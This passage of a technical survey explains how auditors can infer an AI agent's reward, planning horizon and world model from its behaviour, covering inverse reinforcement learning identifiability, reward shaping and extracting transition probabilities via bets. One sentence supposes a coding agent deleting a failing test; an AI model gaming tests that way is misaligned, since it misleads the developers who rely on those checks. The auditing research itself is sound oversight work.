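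Bounds can also be wider than necessary, which leads to overcautious policies. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) therefore derives the tightest bounds that a given Γ allows. The choice of Γ is still a judgement, but randomised data can inform it. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) uses a study that randomised eligibility for a programme, which gives separate bounds on the programme's effect. The researchers look for the smallest Γ that makes their own bounds more cautious than these. An auditor who can randomise an agent's actions in a few situations could set Γ the same way for the rest of the log, assuming confounding is no stronger there.

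## Can the agent's reward be recovered from its actions?

An auditor may know exactly how the environment works and what the agent does in it, and still not know what the agent is trying to achieve. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that the agent's policy maximises in that environment. Kalman asked in 1964 whether an optimal controller's behaviour reveals the cost it minimises, and economists studied similar questions in the 1970s, according to *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021).

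The reward is more useful than a copy of the agent's policy when the environment changes. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars very heavily. Past data are therefore little help in predicting the effects of a lower tax. Economists estimated what car buyers want and used those estimates to simulate other tax rates.

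The largest published application that the survey's authors know of used 110 million trips from Google Maps to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills and scenery. Recommendations based on the estimate improved route quality by 16% to 24%. This improvement does not show that travellers really have the estimated reward, because very different rewards can favour the same routes.

### Rewards that produce the same behaviour

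Some of the ambiguity is harmless. If an agent acts indefinitely, adding the same constant to every reward or multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not affect its choices. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare this to counting money in cents instead of dollars.

*Reward shaping* causes a more serious ambiguity. Let γ be the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 by which the agent multiplies a reward for each step it has to wait. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and replace the reward r(s, a) with

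r(s, a) + γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s),

where E[Φ(s′)] is the average potential of the next state after action a. The new terms are the expected discounted change in potential. If a run visits the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the changes add up to

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + … = −Φ(s₀).

Every potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. Shaping therefore changes the total reward of every policy by −Φ(s₀). The agent cannot affect the state it starts in, so a policy that was best before shaping is still best.

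### One choice, three explanations

Suppose an agent chooses between two actions. L gives a reward of 1 and leads to room A, while R gives a reward of 0 and leads to room B. Leaving either room gives no reward and ends the run. Without discounting, the total reward is 1 for L and 0 for R.

If room B has a potential of 2 and everything else has a potential of 0, R gives a reward of 2, because it raises the potential by 2, and leaving B gives a reward of −2. The totals are still 1 for L and 0 for R, so the agent makes the same choice.

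Suppose a developer then rewires R so that it also leads to A. Under the original reward, L is still better by 1. Under the shaped reward, R gives a reward of 2 and the agent no longer has to leave B, so R is better by 1. The two rewards fit the old log equally well but favour opposite actions in the new environment.

A potential of −1 at A gives another reward that fits the log. Neither action pays anything, and leaving A pays 1. The table shows how much better L is than R under each reward:

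| Reward | Original wiring | R rewired to A | Original wiring, γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L pays 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Leaving A pays 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| R pays 2, leaving B costs 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The agent may like taking action L, it may want what room A offers, or it may like taking action R but dislike leaving B even more. An auditor would probably describe these as three different goals.

The prediction for the rewired environment assumes that the 2 is a reward for taking action R. It could instead be a reward for arriving in B. The agent would then stop receiving it when R no longer led there, and L would remain the better choice. Cao and colleagues cite a 1999 result by Ng, Harada and Russell that shaping of this kind, which depends on the state the agent actually reaches, preserves the best policy in every environment. R always leads to B in the original wiring, so we can't tell from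 the log whether the 2 is for taking R or for arriving in B.

Other predictions are the same whichever of the three rewards the auditor has. If the developer leaves the wiring alone and adds a bonus of 2 to R, all three predict that the agent will switch to R, because the shaping terms still cancel. An auditor who has the wrong member of the family can therefore predict the effect of a known bonus or fine, but not the effect of a change in what the actions do. Economists have worked out more generally which predictions hold for every reward that fits the data.

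### How the agent is assumed to choose

How much a log reveals about the reward also depends on how the agent turns rewards into actions. If the agent always takes the best action, the log shows which action is best, but not by how much. A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because it makes every action equally good.

Many theorems about recovering rewards assume an *entropy-regularised* agent, which earns a bonus for keeping its choices random, with a weight λ that the auditor knows. Its best policy chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/λ), where Q is the action's immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. If λ = 1 and L's Q is 1 higher than the other action's, the agent chooses L 73% of the time. The auditor can reverse this calculation to find how much better one action is than another from how often the agent chooses each. In this example,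 the difference is the natural logarithm of 0.73/0.27, which is about 1.

Economists use the same formula but interpret it differently. In their models, the agent always takes the best action, but part of each action's reward varies randomly and is hidden from the observer. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that the two models predict the same data if the hidden part has a particular distribution. In that case, an observer cannot tell from a log of the agent's actions whether the agent values randomness or has changing tastes.

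An entropy-regularised agent takes every action some of the time, so a long enough log also reveals the environment dynamics if the agent can reach any state from any other. The log may have to be very long, though, because with λ = 1 the agent chooses an action that is worse by 10 only about once in 22,000 decisions.

Cao and colleagues prove that, for this agent in a known environment with a known discount factor, shaping is the only remaining ambiguity. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of nk numbers. The policy supplies only n(k − 1), because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. The n missing numbers are the values v(s) of the states, meaning the total reward the agent can expect from each state onwards. For any choice of these values, exactly one reward produces the observed policy π:

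r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)].

If every v(s) is zero, the reward is λ log π(a|s). This reward is higher for actions the agent takes more often, so it fits any behaviour log perfectly but doesn't explain the behaviour. Cao and colleagues point out that many inverse reinforcement learning methods implicitly assume the agent is short-sighted in this way.

### Assumptions that fix the reward

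Economists usually choose among the remaining rewards by assuming that they know the reward for one action, called the anchor action, in every state. In Rust's study of bus maintenance, the anchor is replacing the engine. The choice frequencies show how much better or worse each other action is than the anchor. These differences and the anchor's known reward determine the value of every state, and then the rewards of the other actions.

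In the example with two rooms, an auditor might assume that R gives a reward of 0 and that leaving either room also gives 0. The data then imply that L gives a reward of 1. If the agent's true reward is the shaped one, these assumptions are wrong but the fit is still perfect, and the auditor will predict that the agent chooses L in the rewired environment when it would choose R.

Kang calls the anchor a normalisation that does not restrict which preferences the model can represent, while *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* calls the same assumption "far from innocuous". Both descriptions are defensible, because a wrong anchor does no harm until the dynamics change. The warning therefore matters to an auditor who wants to predict behaviour in a new environment.

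Another common assumption is that the reward depends only on the state. In the example, this leaves only rewards in which A pays 1 more than B. Kang examines a popular method based on this idea, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which trains one network to distinguish the expert's behaviour from that of a policy trained to imitate it. It recovers the reward only if

- the reward depends on the state alone,
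- the dynamics are deterministic,
- the states are sufficiently connected and the data cover them, and
- training reaches an exact equilibrium.

If any of these conditions fails, the shaping ambiguity returns.

### Comparing environments and discount factors

An auditor can avoid such assumptions by observing how an agent with the same reward behaves under different conditions. In the rewired environment, both actions lead to A, so what happens next cannot affect the choice. This one additional experiment is enough to distinguish the three rewards, because an agent that has adapted to the new wiring would choose L 73% of the time under the original reward, 50% under the reward for leaving A and 27% under the shaped reward.

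Observing a less patient agent with the same reward would also help tell the possible rewards apart. If γ is 0.5, the penalty for leaving B counts only half as much, and L and R become equally good under the shaped reward. The agent would then choose L 50% of the time under the shaped reward, 73% under the original reward and 62% under the reward for leaving A.

Cao and colleagues prove a general version for entropy-regularised agents. Suppose two agents have the same reward but different environments or discount factors. Each policy gives a formula for the reward in terms of that agent's state values, and the two formulas must agree:

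λ log π₁(a|s) + v₁(s) − γ₁E₁[v₁(s′)] = λ log π₂(a|s) + v₂(s) − γ₂E₂[v₂(s′)].

Each pair of state and action gives one such equation, and the equations have 2n unknown values. If the agents' conditions differ enough, the equations determine the reward up to a constant.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned "differ enough" into a condition that an auditor can check. The auditor puts the coefficients of the 2n unknowns into a matrix, with one row for each state and action. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when this matrix has rank 2n − 1, meaning that 2n − 1 of the equations are independent. The rank cannot reach 2n because no behaviour can reveal the constant.

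If only the discount factors differ, the condition is simpler. The actions must have varied enough effects that only constant potentials have the same expected next value under every action. If every action affects a state variable in the same way, the discount factor makes no difference to how the agent treats that variable.

Rolland and colleagues tested the condition on 100 randomly generated pairs of environments with 18 states and 5 actions. The rank was 35 every time, as required. The condition also held in a 100-square grid when the agents' moves went astray with different probabilities, and when only their discount factors differed. These tests used exact dynamics, but small errors in estimated dynamics can change the rank, so the researchers also derived how accurate the estimates must be for the check to be reliable.

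The condition always fails if the environment contains an *exogenous variable*, one that changes regardless of what the agent does. A heating controller might get a higher reward on sunny days, but it cannot affect the weather, so its choices would not reveal this. Observing more agents does not help, even if the weather follows a different pattern for each.

An auditor may be able to predict an agent's behaviour without identifying its reward. Rolland and colleagues show that every reward that fits two observed agents gives the right policy in a new environment if and only if observing an agent there would not narrow the set of possible rewards further. In a windy version of the grid with 400 states, observing agents in four environments with different winds was enough to predict the best policy under any other distribution of wind, although the reward itself remained unidentified. The part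 of the reward left undetermined would matter if a later environment gave the agent control over the wind.

They also studied a simulated company that decides how much to invest while its productivity varies at random. The rank was 552, but identification required 799, so the reward could not be recovered. When they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and investment, the data determined the three weights exactly. The assumption supplied the missing information, so the accuracy of the recovered reward depends on whether those are the right features.

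### When the auditor chooses the environments

Amin and Singh show how much an auditor can learn by designing the experiments. They assume that the agent always acts optimally, that its reward depends only on the state, and that the auditor can build any environment on a fixed set of states and observe the agent's complete policy in each one.

The auditor first looks for the states with the highest and lowest rewards. It puts the states into pairs and lets the agent either stay in its current state or move to the other state in the pair. If the agent stays, its current state has at least as high a reward as the other. The auditor tests every pair at once in each environment, which halves the number of candidates.

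Next, in each remaining state, the agent chooses between staying there for good and taking a gamble that leads permanently to the best state with probability p and to the worst otherwise. If the agent is indifferent when p is 0.3, the state's reward lies 30% of the way from the worst to the best. The auditor finds the value of p at which the agent is indifferent by repeatedly halving the range of possible values, again for all states at once. With 100 states, about 20 environments determine every reward to within 1% of the range between the worst and best rewards. Richens and colleagues use the same kind of choice to measure probabilities when the agent's goal is known and the environment is unknown.

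Even this procedure cannot rule out that the agent has the same reward everywhere and is choosing arbitrarily, a case Amin and Singh set aside.

Few auditors can build any environment they like, so Amin and Singh also consider one who can only place walls in a maze. If a mouse always takes the shortest path to square x, square y may have no reward, or a smaller one that the mouse collects only when y is on the way. Placing walls so that x is far away and y is close can show which is true. Their method chooses mazes by how many possible rewards each is guaranteed to rule out, and needs only a logarithmic factor more mazes than the best possible strategy.

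In simulations on a 10 by 10 grid, one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. With a single maze, even the best method tested had an average error of more than 5 in the square it misjudged most.

All these experiments work only if the agent adapts to each new environment or a developer retrains it there. Otherwise the auditor may calculate a reward from old habits that do not maximise anything in the new maze.

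### Unknown planning horizons

The theorem about two discount factors requires the auditor to know both of them. Suppose one agent chooses L 73% of the time and another with the same reward chooses it 50% of the time. If their discount factors are 1 and 0.5 respectively, the shaped reward fits, and the auditor should predict R after the rewiring. If the auditor swaps the discount factors by mistake, they will infer that L gives 2 more reward than R immediately but leads to a room that gives 2 less. This reward fits the data just as well, but it would lead the auditor to predict L after the rewiring.

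In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) measured how often such mistakes matter. They simulated entropy-regularised agents with the same reward and different discount factors, then tried combinations of discount factors in steps of 0.01. In a small test environment with two agents, every combination had a reward that reproduced both policies exactly, and this reward was unique up to a constant. About 40% of these rewards did badly on new tasks, with an error above 0.5 on the paper's measure.

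That figure is the share of the combinations in one small environment, so it doesn't estimate how often real audits would fail. But it does show that a unique reward and a perfect fit, even together, are weak evidence that the reward is right.

Once a third agent was added, only the true discount factors had a reward that fitted in all three environments the researchers tested. Each additional agent adds more equations than unknowns, so a wrong set of discount factors is more likely to produce a contradiction.

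Yao and colleagues also developed two methods that estimate the reward and the discount factors together from three agents. The average error on new tasks was at most 0.04 in five of the six combinations of method and environment, and 0.21 in the other. The estimated discount factors were in the right order but not always close to the true values, so an auditor could use them to tell which agent is more patient, but not by how much.

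### When the dynamics are unknown too

So far in this section, the auditor has known the environment dynamics. In the main example, u = −0.7x is the best policy when a = 1.2, b = 1 and the cost is 0.56x² + u². It is also the best policy when a = 0.85, b = 0.5 and the cost is 1.61x² + u², and both environments produce the same log. An auditor who doesn't know the dynamics therefore cannot tell from the log whether an agent that tolerates deviations is running a strong heater or an agent that dislikes them is running a weak one.

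Geadah, Arbelaiz and colleagues (2025), in *Inferring System and Optimal Control Parameters of Closed-Loop Systems from Partial Observations*, derive two equations that connect the dynamics, the costs and the fraction of a deviation that carries over. With one state variable and an effort penalty of 1, one of them is equivalent to the earlier condition for an optimal gain, k = bP(a − bk). The other brings in the state penalty, q:

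P = q + aP(a − bk).

Since k is 0.7 and a − bk is 0.5, the condition for the gain gives P = 1.4/b, and the other equation then gives

q = 1.05/b − 0.49.

Every value of b between 0 and about 2.14 therefore has a positive state penalty under which the observed policy is optimal. Assuming that the agent is optimal rules out environments where b is zero or negative, because the actions would be useless or harmful there and the agent would not take them. But the remaining values of *a* range from 0.5 to 2, so the auditor still cannot tell whether deviations would grow if someone switched the agent off. They would grow if q is below 0.98 and shrink if it is above.

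The two explanations also make different predictions about a new environment. If a developer retrained the agent whose cost is 1.61x² + u² in the environment with a = 1.2 and b = 1, its gain would rise from 0.7 to about 0.87.

Geadah and colleagues consider an observer with even less information than this log contains. The observer has noisy measurements of the state, as a neuroscientist might have from a brain recording, but no record of the actions. If the system runs indefinitely, the observer can determine from those measurements how the combined system behaves, but cannot determine the dynamics and costs separately.

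They describe several remedies. An observer who knows all but one of the quantities can often solve the equations for the missing one. An observer who also records the actions, even with noise, can recover k from the data. Knowing b as well then allows the observer to calculate *a*, although with several state variables many combinations of state and effort penalties may still fit. In the main example the log already contains the actions, so the observer still needs only b, which can be found by probing.

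Another remedy is to observe an agent with a deadline. As the end approaches, each action affects fewer future deviations, so the agent reacts less strongly. If the same state penalty also applies at the end of the run, the gain for the last action is 0.43 in the environment with a = 1.2 and b = 1, and 0.49 in the one with a = 0.85 and b = 0.5. The last few steps therefore distinguish two explanations that fit an endless log equally well. When b and the effort penalty are known, Geadah and colleagues recover both a and the state penalty from such runs without seeing the actions.

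*Structure and Conditioning in Finite-Horizon Continuous-Time Inverse Linear Quadratic Regulation* shows that, under further conditions, the noiseless data that determine such an agent's dynamics also determine its costs up to an overall scale, which the auditor fixes.

A deadline can help recover an agent's reward even when the dynamics are known. With three state variables and one action, a constant policy has three numbers, too few to determine the six in a general quadratic state penalty. *Inverse optimal control for averaged cost per stage linear quadratic regulators* (2023) finds that different state penalties can lead to the same policy when a system runs indefinitely. *Statistically consistent inverse optimal control for discrete-time indefinite linear-quadratic systems* (2022) proves that the changing policy of an agent with a deadline identifies the state penalty if the effort penalty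 is known.

Many industrial controllers plan ahead over a limited period but make a new plan of the same length at every step. The end of the plan is always equally far away, so their reactions do not change in the way that would help an auditor recover their costs. *Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems* (2026) considers such controllers when costs rise in proportion to a state or an action, such as a price per unit of fuel. An auditor cannot recover these costs for states and actions together, but may be able to recover one kind if the other is known.

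### Goals or irrationality?

All of these methods assume a rule by which the agent turns its reward into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann considered what happens without that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They describe an agent as a reward and a planner. The planner is whatever procedure turns the reward into a policy, and an observer sees only the policy.

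The agent that chooses L 73% of the time may be trying to maximise its reward, with some randomness, when L gives a reward of 1. It may be trying to minimise its reward, with the same randomness, when L gives a reward of −1. Or its planner may ignore the reward and choose L 73% of the time out of habit.

An agent that minimises a reward behaves exactly like one that maximises the negative of that reward, whatever the dynamics and however patient the agent is. Observing it in more environments therefore cannot show which of the two it is doing. This makes the problem harder than reward shaping, which could be detected by changing where a single action leads.

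Preferring the simplest explanation does not help either. Describing the minimiser takes only two more minus signs than describing the maximiser's planner and reward. The habit is simpler than both in one respect, because it needs no reward. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer must add assumptions about the agent that neither its behaviour nor a preference for simplicity can supply.

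An auditor who only wants to predict actions can use either description, because the maximiser and the minimiser will do the same things in every environment. The difference matters when the auditor has to decide whether an action was a mistake. Suppose a coding agent deletes a failing test. Its reward may favour deleting the test, or it may have planned badly for a reward that favours working code, and a developer would respond differently in each case.

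One reply is to allow only a limited family of planners. The experiments by Yao and colleagues are a small example, since the discount factor is part of the planner. Yao and colleagues recovered something about both the planner and the reward because they assumed that every agent was a maximiser and that all the agents had the same reward. A wider family could include common errors, such as overlooking rare outcomes, but each addition gives the auditor more ways to explain the same behaviour.

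An auditor can also add data from tasks where the reward is already known. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a study of professional tennis players that assumes the server's only reward is winning the game, and uses the choice of serve to infer what the server believes. Similarly, an auditor could have an AI agent play games with known scoring rules, learn what planning errors it makes, and use this to infer its reward in other tasks. This works only if the agent pursues the score in the games and plans the same way outside them.

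An auditor of an AI agent may also have its training records, which have no equivalent for human subjects. If training repeatedly strengthened behaviour that earned a higher score, it is unlikely to have produced a planner that tries to minimise that score. But the auditor cannot tell from the records whether the agent learned to value the score itself or something that usually accompanied a high score in training. To find out, the auditor would need situations where one occurs without the other.

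## Can behaviour reveal the agent's beliefs about the world?

An auditor who sets the agent's goals does not have to infer them and can use the agent's choices as evidence of how the environment works. In the main example, an auditor who knew the cost function could recover a and b this way, but only because the environment was linear and the policy was exactly optimal.

Richens and colleagues prove a result with much weaker assumptions about the agent. The environment must have a finite number of states, and its probabilities must not change over time. The agent must be able to get from any state to any other and see which state it is in. If it is also reasonably good at enough multi-step goals, its policy determines every transition probability P(s′ | s, a) to within a known error. The result holds however developers built or trained the agent.

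### Turning choices into probabilities

The method offers the agent a choice between two bets. Suppose a maintenance robot looks after a machine that often stalls, and an auditor wants to know how likely a restart is to get it running again. The true probability is 0.3. The auditor tells the robot to achieve either of these goals:

- Switch on a green lamp, then restart the stalled machine ten times, with at most k of the restarts working.
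- Switch on a red lamp, then restart the stalled machine ten times, with more than k of the restarts working.

The robot has no deadline, so it can always wait for the machine to stall again. It cannot control how many restarts work, so the better lamp depends only on k and the probability that a restart works:

| k | Chance of success with green | Chance of success with red |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 85% |
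| 2 | 38% | 62% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 4 | 85% | 15% |

A perfect robot chooses red when k is 2 or less and green when k is 3 or more. The auditor finds the smallest k for which the robot chooses green, subtracts one half and divides by the number of restarts. With 10 restarts, this gives 2.5/10 = 0.25. With 100 restarts, the robot would switch to green at k = 30 and the estimate would be 0.295.

The auditor only has to see which lamp the robot turns on, so nobody needs to carry out the restarts. For 100 restarts, the auditor can find the value of k at which the robot's choice changes with about seven queries, by repeatedly halving the range of possible values.

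An imperfect robot may switch too early or too late. The failure rate δ is the largest fraction by which the agent's chance of achieving a goal falls short of the best possible chance. If δ is 0.5, the robot may choose the worse lamp as long as that lamp gives it at least half the better lamp's chance of success. With ten restarts, it could then switch at 2, 3 or 4, giving an estimate of 0.15, 0.25 or 0.35.

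Richens and colleagues derive a general limit on the error. They define the depth n of a goal as the number of sub-goals the agent must achieve in order. The bet on ten restarts has a depth of 21, because the lamp counts as one sub-goal and each restart as two (pressing the button when the machine has stalled, and getting the required result). If the failure rate is at most δ for goals up to depth n, then

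|estimate − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The limit is largest when P = 0.5. With a failure rate of 0.1, it is √(0.5/45) ≈ 0.105 at depth 51 and √(0.5/450) ≈ 0.033 at depth 501. Greater depth can make up for a high failure rate. An agent whose chance of success is only a tenth of the best possible still reveals P to within 0.1 at depth 501.

The guarantee is weaker for rare events. If P is 0.01 and the failure rate is 0.1, the error can be about 0.007 at a depth of 501, or two thirds of P. At a depth of 51, it can be twice P. An agent can therefore meet the theorem's standard of competence without learning how likely a rare accident is, which may be what the auditor most wants to know.

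### Choosing the goals

An ordinary log is not enough, because the auditor needs to choose the goals. A log contains the agent's actions under goals its users set, and users rarely ask an agent to bet on how often a restart works. Recovering the dynamics in this way requires behaviour under several goals, whereas recovering a reward generally requires behaviour in several environments.

The agent also has to understand the goals. In the logical notation that Richens and colleagues use, the bet on ten restarts lists all 1,024 possible orders of success and failure. Their proof requires the agent to be competent only at a small set of such goals, and they also give a version with simpler goals. For example, the robot might choose between betting that one restart works and betting that m restarts in a row fail. If P is 0.3, three failures in a row have a 34% chance and four have a 24% chance,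 so a perfect robot bets on the failures when m is 3 and on the single success when m is 4. The first choice implies that P is at most 0.318, and the second implies that it is at least 0.276.

Cifuentes (2026) proves in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* that goals with only two alternatives are enough in general. For agents that do not choose at random and have a failure rate below one half, the error shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n, which is faster than the 1/√n in the original limit, even though the agent has to do well at far fewer kinds of goal.

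Richens and colleagues tested the simpler version in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents learned from recordings of random actions, between 500 and 10,000 steps long, and the researchers trained ten agents on each length. At every length, the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The method still recovered the transition probabilities fairly well from the agents with more training, with these average errors:

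| Training steps | Depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

A low average failure rate on long goals therefore seems to be enough in practice, at least in a small environment. The errors level off because these agents plan with a model learned from their training data. Testing them on longer goals measures that model more precisely but cannot correct its mistakes.

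Since the researchers gave the agents an explicit world model, this experiment cannot show whether other agents acquire one. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) provides some evidence from an agent trained without one to control a simulated arm with two joints. The agent learned only four goals, all about the position of the arm's fingertip. A model of the arm's dynamics was extracted from the agent and used to train a new policy, which did almost as well as possible on three test tasks. Across agents with networks of different sizes, those that performed better almost always produced more accurate models, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between performance and model error. But this method uses the agent's Q-values, its internal estimates of how much long-run reward each action will bring, which are not available to an auditor who sees only actions.

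### Why immediate goals are not enough

Suppose the robot can restart the machine or replace a fuse, and its goal is to have the machine running at the next step. If it chooses to restart, the auditor can conclude that a restart is at least as likely to work as a new fuse. The auditor can't tell how likely each is to work, since the probabilities could be 0.9 and 0.8, or 0.02 and 0.01.

Richens and colleagues prove that, for every agent that pursues only immediate outcomes, no method can use the agent's behaviour to narrow the range of any single transition probability, which could be anything from 0 to 1. This holds even if the agent is perfect at all such goals. The auditor can still learn which action is better for each outcome, but not by how much. The proof uses an environment where all actions have the same effects, so every choice is optimal whatever the probabilities are.

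Longer goals solve this problem because they let the auditor compare a probability with powers of itself. If P is the probability of success, the agent's choice between one success and three failures in a row depends on whether P is larger than (1 − P)³, which is true for only some values of P.

Under strong assumptions, a 1970 theorem by Conant and Ashby proves that the best controller always takes the same action in the same state. Richens and colleagues argue that this is much weaker than the theorem's apparent conclusion, that every good controller must be a model of the system it controls. A controller that takes a single action regardless of the state would also act the same way whenever a state recurs, but nobody could predict anything about the environment from it.

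### The environment or the agent's model of it?

Suppose the robot wrongly believes that restarts work 80% of the time. In the bet on ten restarts, it switches from red to green at k = 8, and the auditor calculates a probability of 0.75, although the true probability is still 0.3.

The theorem does not apply to this robot because the robot is not competent. When k is 7, it chooses red, which has a 0.2% chance of success, although green would have a 99.8% chance. An auditor who assumed competence would report something false about the robot.

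The same calculation can correctly describe the robot's beliefs. Richens and colleagues show that their method recovers the agent's own model, with the same limit on the error, if the agent performs nearly as well as possible *according to that model*. The agent must therefore have a world model and make choices that are mostly consistent with it, but it may still plan imperfectly.

The method can also produce estimates for an agent without a world model. For example, a robot that always switches on the green lamp out of habit would give an estimate of zero for every outcome. The auditor can detect this case because the estimated probabilities of all the possible outcomes of an action should add up to about 1. Passing this check shows that the agent's choices are consistent, but not that it consults a model to make them. Richens and colleagues say only that the policy contains the information.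 They also note that their method can underestimate the knowledge of an agent that has an accurate model but plans badly. Examining the network's internals might reveal what such an agent has learned.

To decide whether an extracted model describes the environment, the auditor needs evidence that the agent is competent. If the agent achieves a goal 60% of the time, its failure rate on that goal is at most 0.4, because the best possible chance cannot exceed 100%. But for the bets closest to the switch, the best possible chance is only about 50%, so even a perfect agent can show only that its failure rate is at most about 0.5. This bound is still useful because it limits the error to about 0.045 at a depth of 501.

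But each attempt at a goal of that depth involves 250 restarts. An auditor who can have the agent carry them out could simply count how many work. The method is more valuable when such trials are dangerous or expensive, but the auditor then has to infer the agent's competence from its success at other tasks. That is risky because, as Lu and colleagues observed, an agent can succeed while being wrong about dynamics that don't affect its tasks. A robot that has always called an engineer could have an excellent record without knowing anything about restarts.

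### Random choices and limited sensors

The original theorem assumes that the agent always makes the same choice in the same situation. Cifuentes extends it to agents that choose at random, provided that their failure rate is below one half. This condition is necessary for bets of this kind, because a robot that knows nothing about the machine can pick a lamp by tossing a coin and fail only half the time, whatever k is.

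The guarantee is also somewhat weaker for random agents. For P = 0.5 and a failure rate of 0.1, the limit on the error is about 0.19 at a depth of 51 and 0.046 at a depth of 501, compared with 0.105 and 0.033 before.

These limits assume that the auditor knows which lamp the robot is more likely to choose. A single query shows only one choice, so the auditor has to repeat it. If the robot chooses red 55% of the time, the auditor needs about 400 repetitions to be fairly confident that red is the favourite. A related method recovers a causal model from an agent's responses to changes in its environment. Levine lists a similar open problem for that method, which is how many experiments it needs when each query returns only a sampled action.

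Cifuentes also proves that the theorem holds when the agent cannot see the full state, which seems surprising. A robot with no sensors cannot tell whether the machine has stalled or whether a restart has worked. But if it keeps pressing buttons at random, it will eventually have restarted the stalled machine ten times. It only needs to know the probability of success to choose the right lamp at the start. The robot can therefore achieve the goal without ever finding out that it has.

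This result depends on the goals having no time limit and referring to the true state of the machine. Cifuentes warns that it may fail if the agent also has to be quick, because acting at random is slow. It can also fail if the goals refer to what the robot's display shows. If the display shows the same reading in every state, the best policy for such goals does not depend on P, so the auditor cannot recover P from it. Goals for real agents often concern what the agent can observe, such as a test report, so this second limitation may matter in practice.

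### Predicting choices in a changed environment

A perfect table of transition probabilities may not be enough to predict what an agent will do when its environment changes. Suppose a patient's blood pressure and recovery change together from one step to the next. The table can be the same whether blood pressure affects recovery or recovery affects blood pressure. An agent can achieve any goal in this environment using only the table, but it needs to know the direction of the effect to predict how a blood-pressure drug would affect recovery. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals.

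Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, study an observer who wants to predict an AI's choices in an environment where nobody has tested it. The observer knows the utility that the AI maximises (a numerical score, like a reward) but does not set its goals. They also know the effects of every decision in the training environment, and assume that the AI is *grounded*, meaning that its beliefs about these effects are correct.

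In their main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. Each patient has a blood pressure of 0 or 1, and the utility is 1 if the patient recovers and 0 otherwise. There are five equally common types of patient, which the observer cannot distinguish:

| Type | Blood pressure | Recovers with A | Recovers with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | no | yes |
| 2 | 0 | no | yes |
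| 3 | 0 | yes | no |
| 4 | 1 | yes | yes |
| 5 | 0 | no | no |

Treatment A cures 40% of patients and B cures 60%, so the AI prefers B. A hospital then considers using the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which sets their blood pressure to 1. The drug makes no difference to types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure is already 1. But the training data contain no patients of types 2, 3 and 5 with a blood pressure of 1, so the AI could believe anything about how they would respond.

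Bellot and colleagues describe two world models that fit the data equally well. In one, A would cure 20% of the patients taking the second drug and B would cure 80%. In the other, A would cure 80% and B 40%. A grounded AI could have either model, and the two lead to opposite choices.

The *preference gap* between two decisions is the difference between the utilities that the AI expects from them in the new environment. The gap in favour of B is lowest if types 2, 3 and 5 would all recover with A and none of them would recover with B. A would then cure 80% and B 40%, a gap of −0.4. The gap in favour of A is lowest in the opposite case, where A would cure 20% and B would cure everyone, a gap of −0.8. Both lower bounds are negative, so the observer cannot rule out either treatment.

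B's advantage over A therefore lies between −0.4 and 0.8. The middle, 0.2, comes from the patients whose blood pressure was already 1, among whom B cures one more type than A. The range extends 0.6 on each side because the other 60% of patients could respond in any way. The observer can rule out a decision only if the advantage in the existing data is larger than the share of patients for whom there are no data. If 90% of patients already had a blood pressure of 1 and B's advantage in the data were still 0.2, the range would be 0.1 to 0.3, and the observer could predict B.

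### Narrowing the range

Data from more environments can reduce the share of patients whose responses are unknown. Suppose the hospital plans to fix both blood pressure and diet, and only 20% of patients in the training environment already have the required values of both. The responses of the other 80% are unknown. If the observer also has data from a clinic that fixes patients' diets, and 70% of patients there have the required blood pressure, the unknown share falls to 30%. Bellot and colleagues prove that the observer can combine the most informative environments for each decision. The AI must be grounded in all of these environments, because data that only the observer has seen do not limit what the AI may believe.

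Knowledge of causes also helps. Suppose the observer and the AI both know that nothing hidden affects both blood pressure and recovery. Patients whose blood pressure happens to be 1 should then respond like those whose blood pressure the drug sets to 1. In the data, A cures half of these patients and B cures all of them, so the AI would choose B. The five types in the example violate this assumption, because a patient's type determines both blood pressure and the response to treatment.

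If the AI learns that something about blood pressure has changed, but not what, the observer cannot predict anything. The AI might assume that a blood pressure of 1 now occurs only in type 3. If it also believes that these patients still respond only to A, it will expect A to cure every patient with a blood pressure of 1 and B to cure none. It could just as well assume that a blood pressure of 1 now occurs only in type 1, for which B works and A does not. Bellot and colleagues prove that the gap can be as low as −1, the worst possible value, whatever the training data contain.

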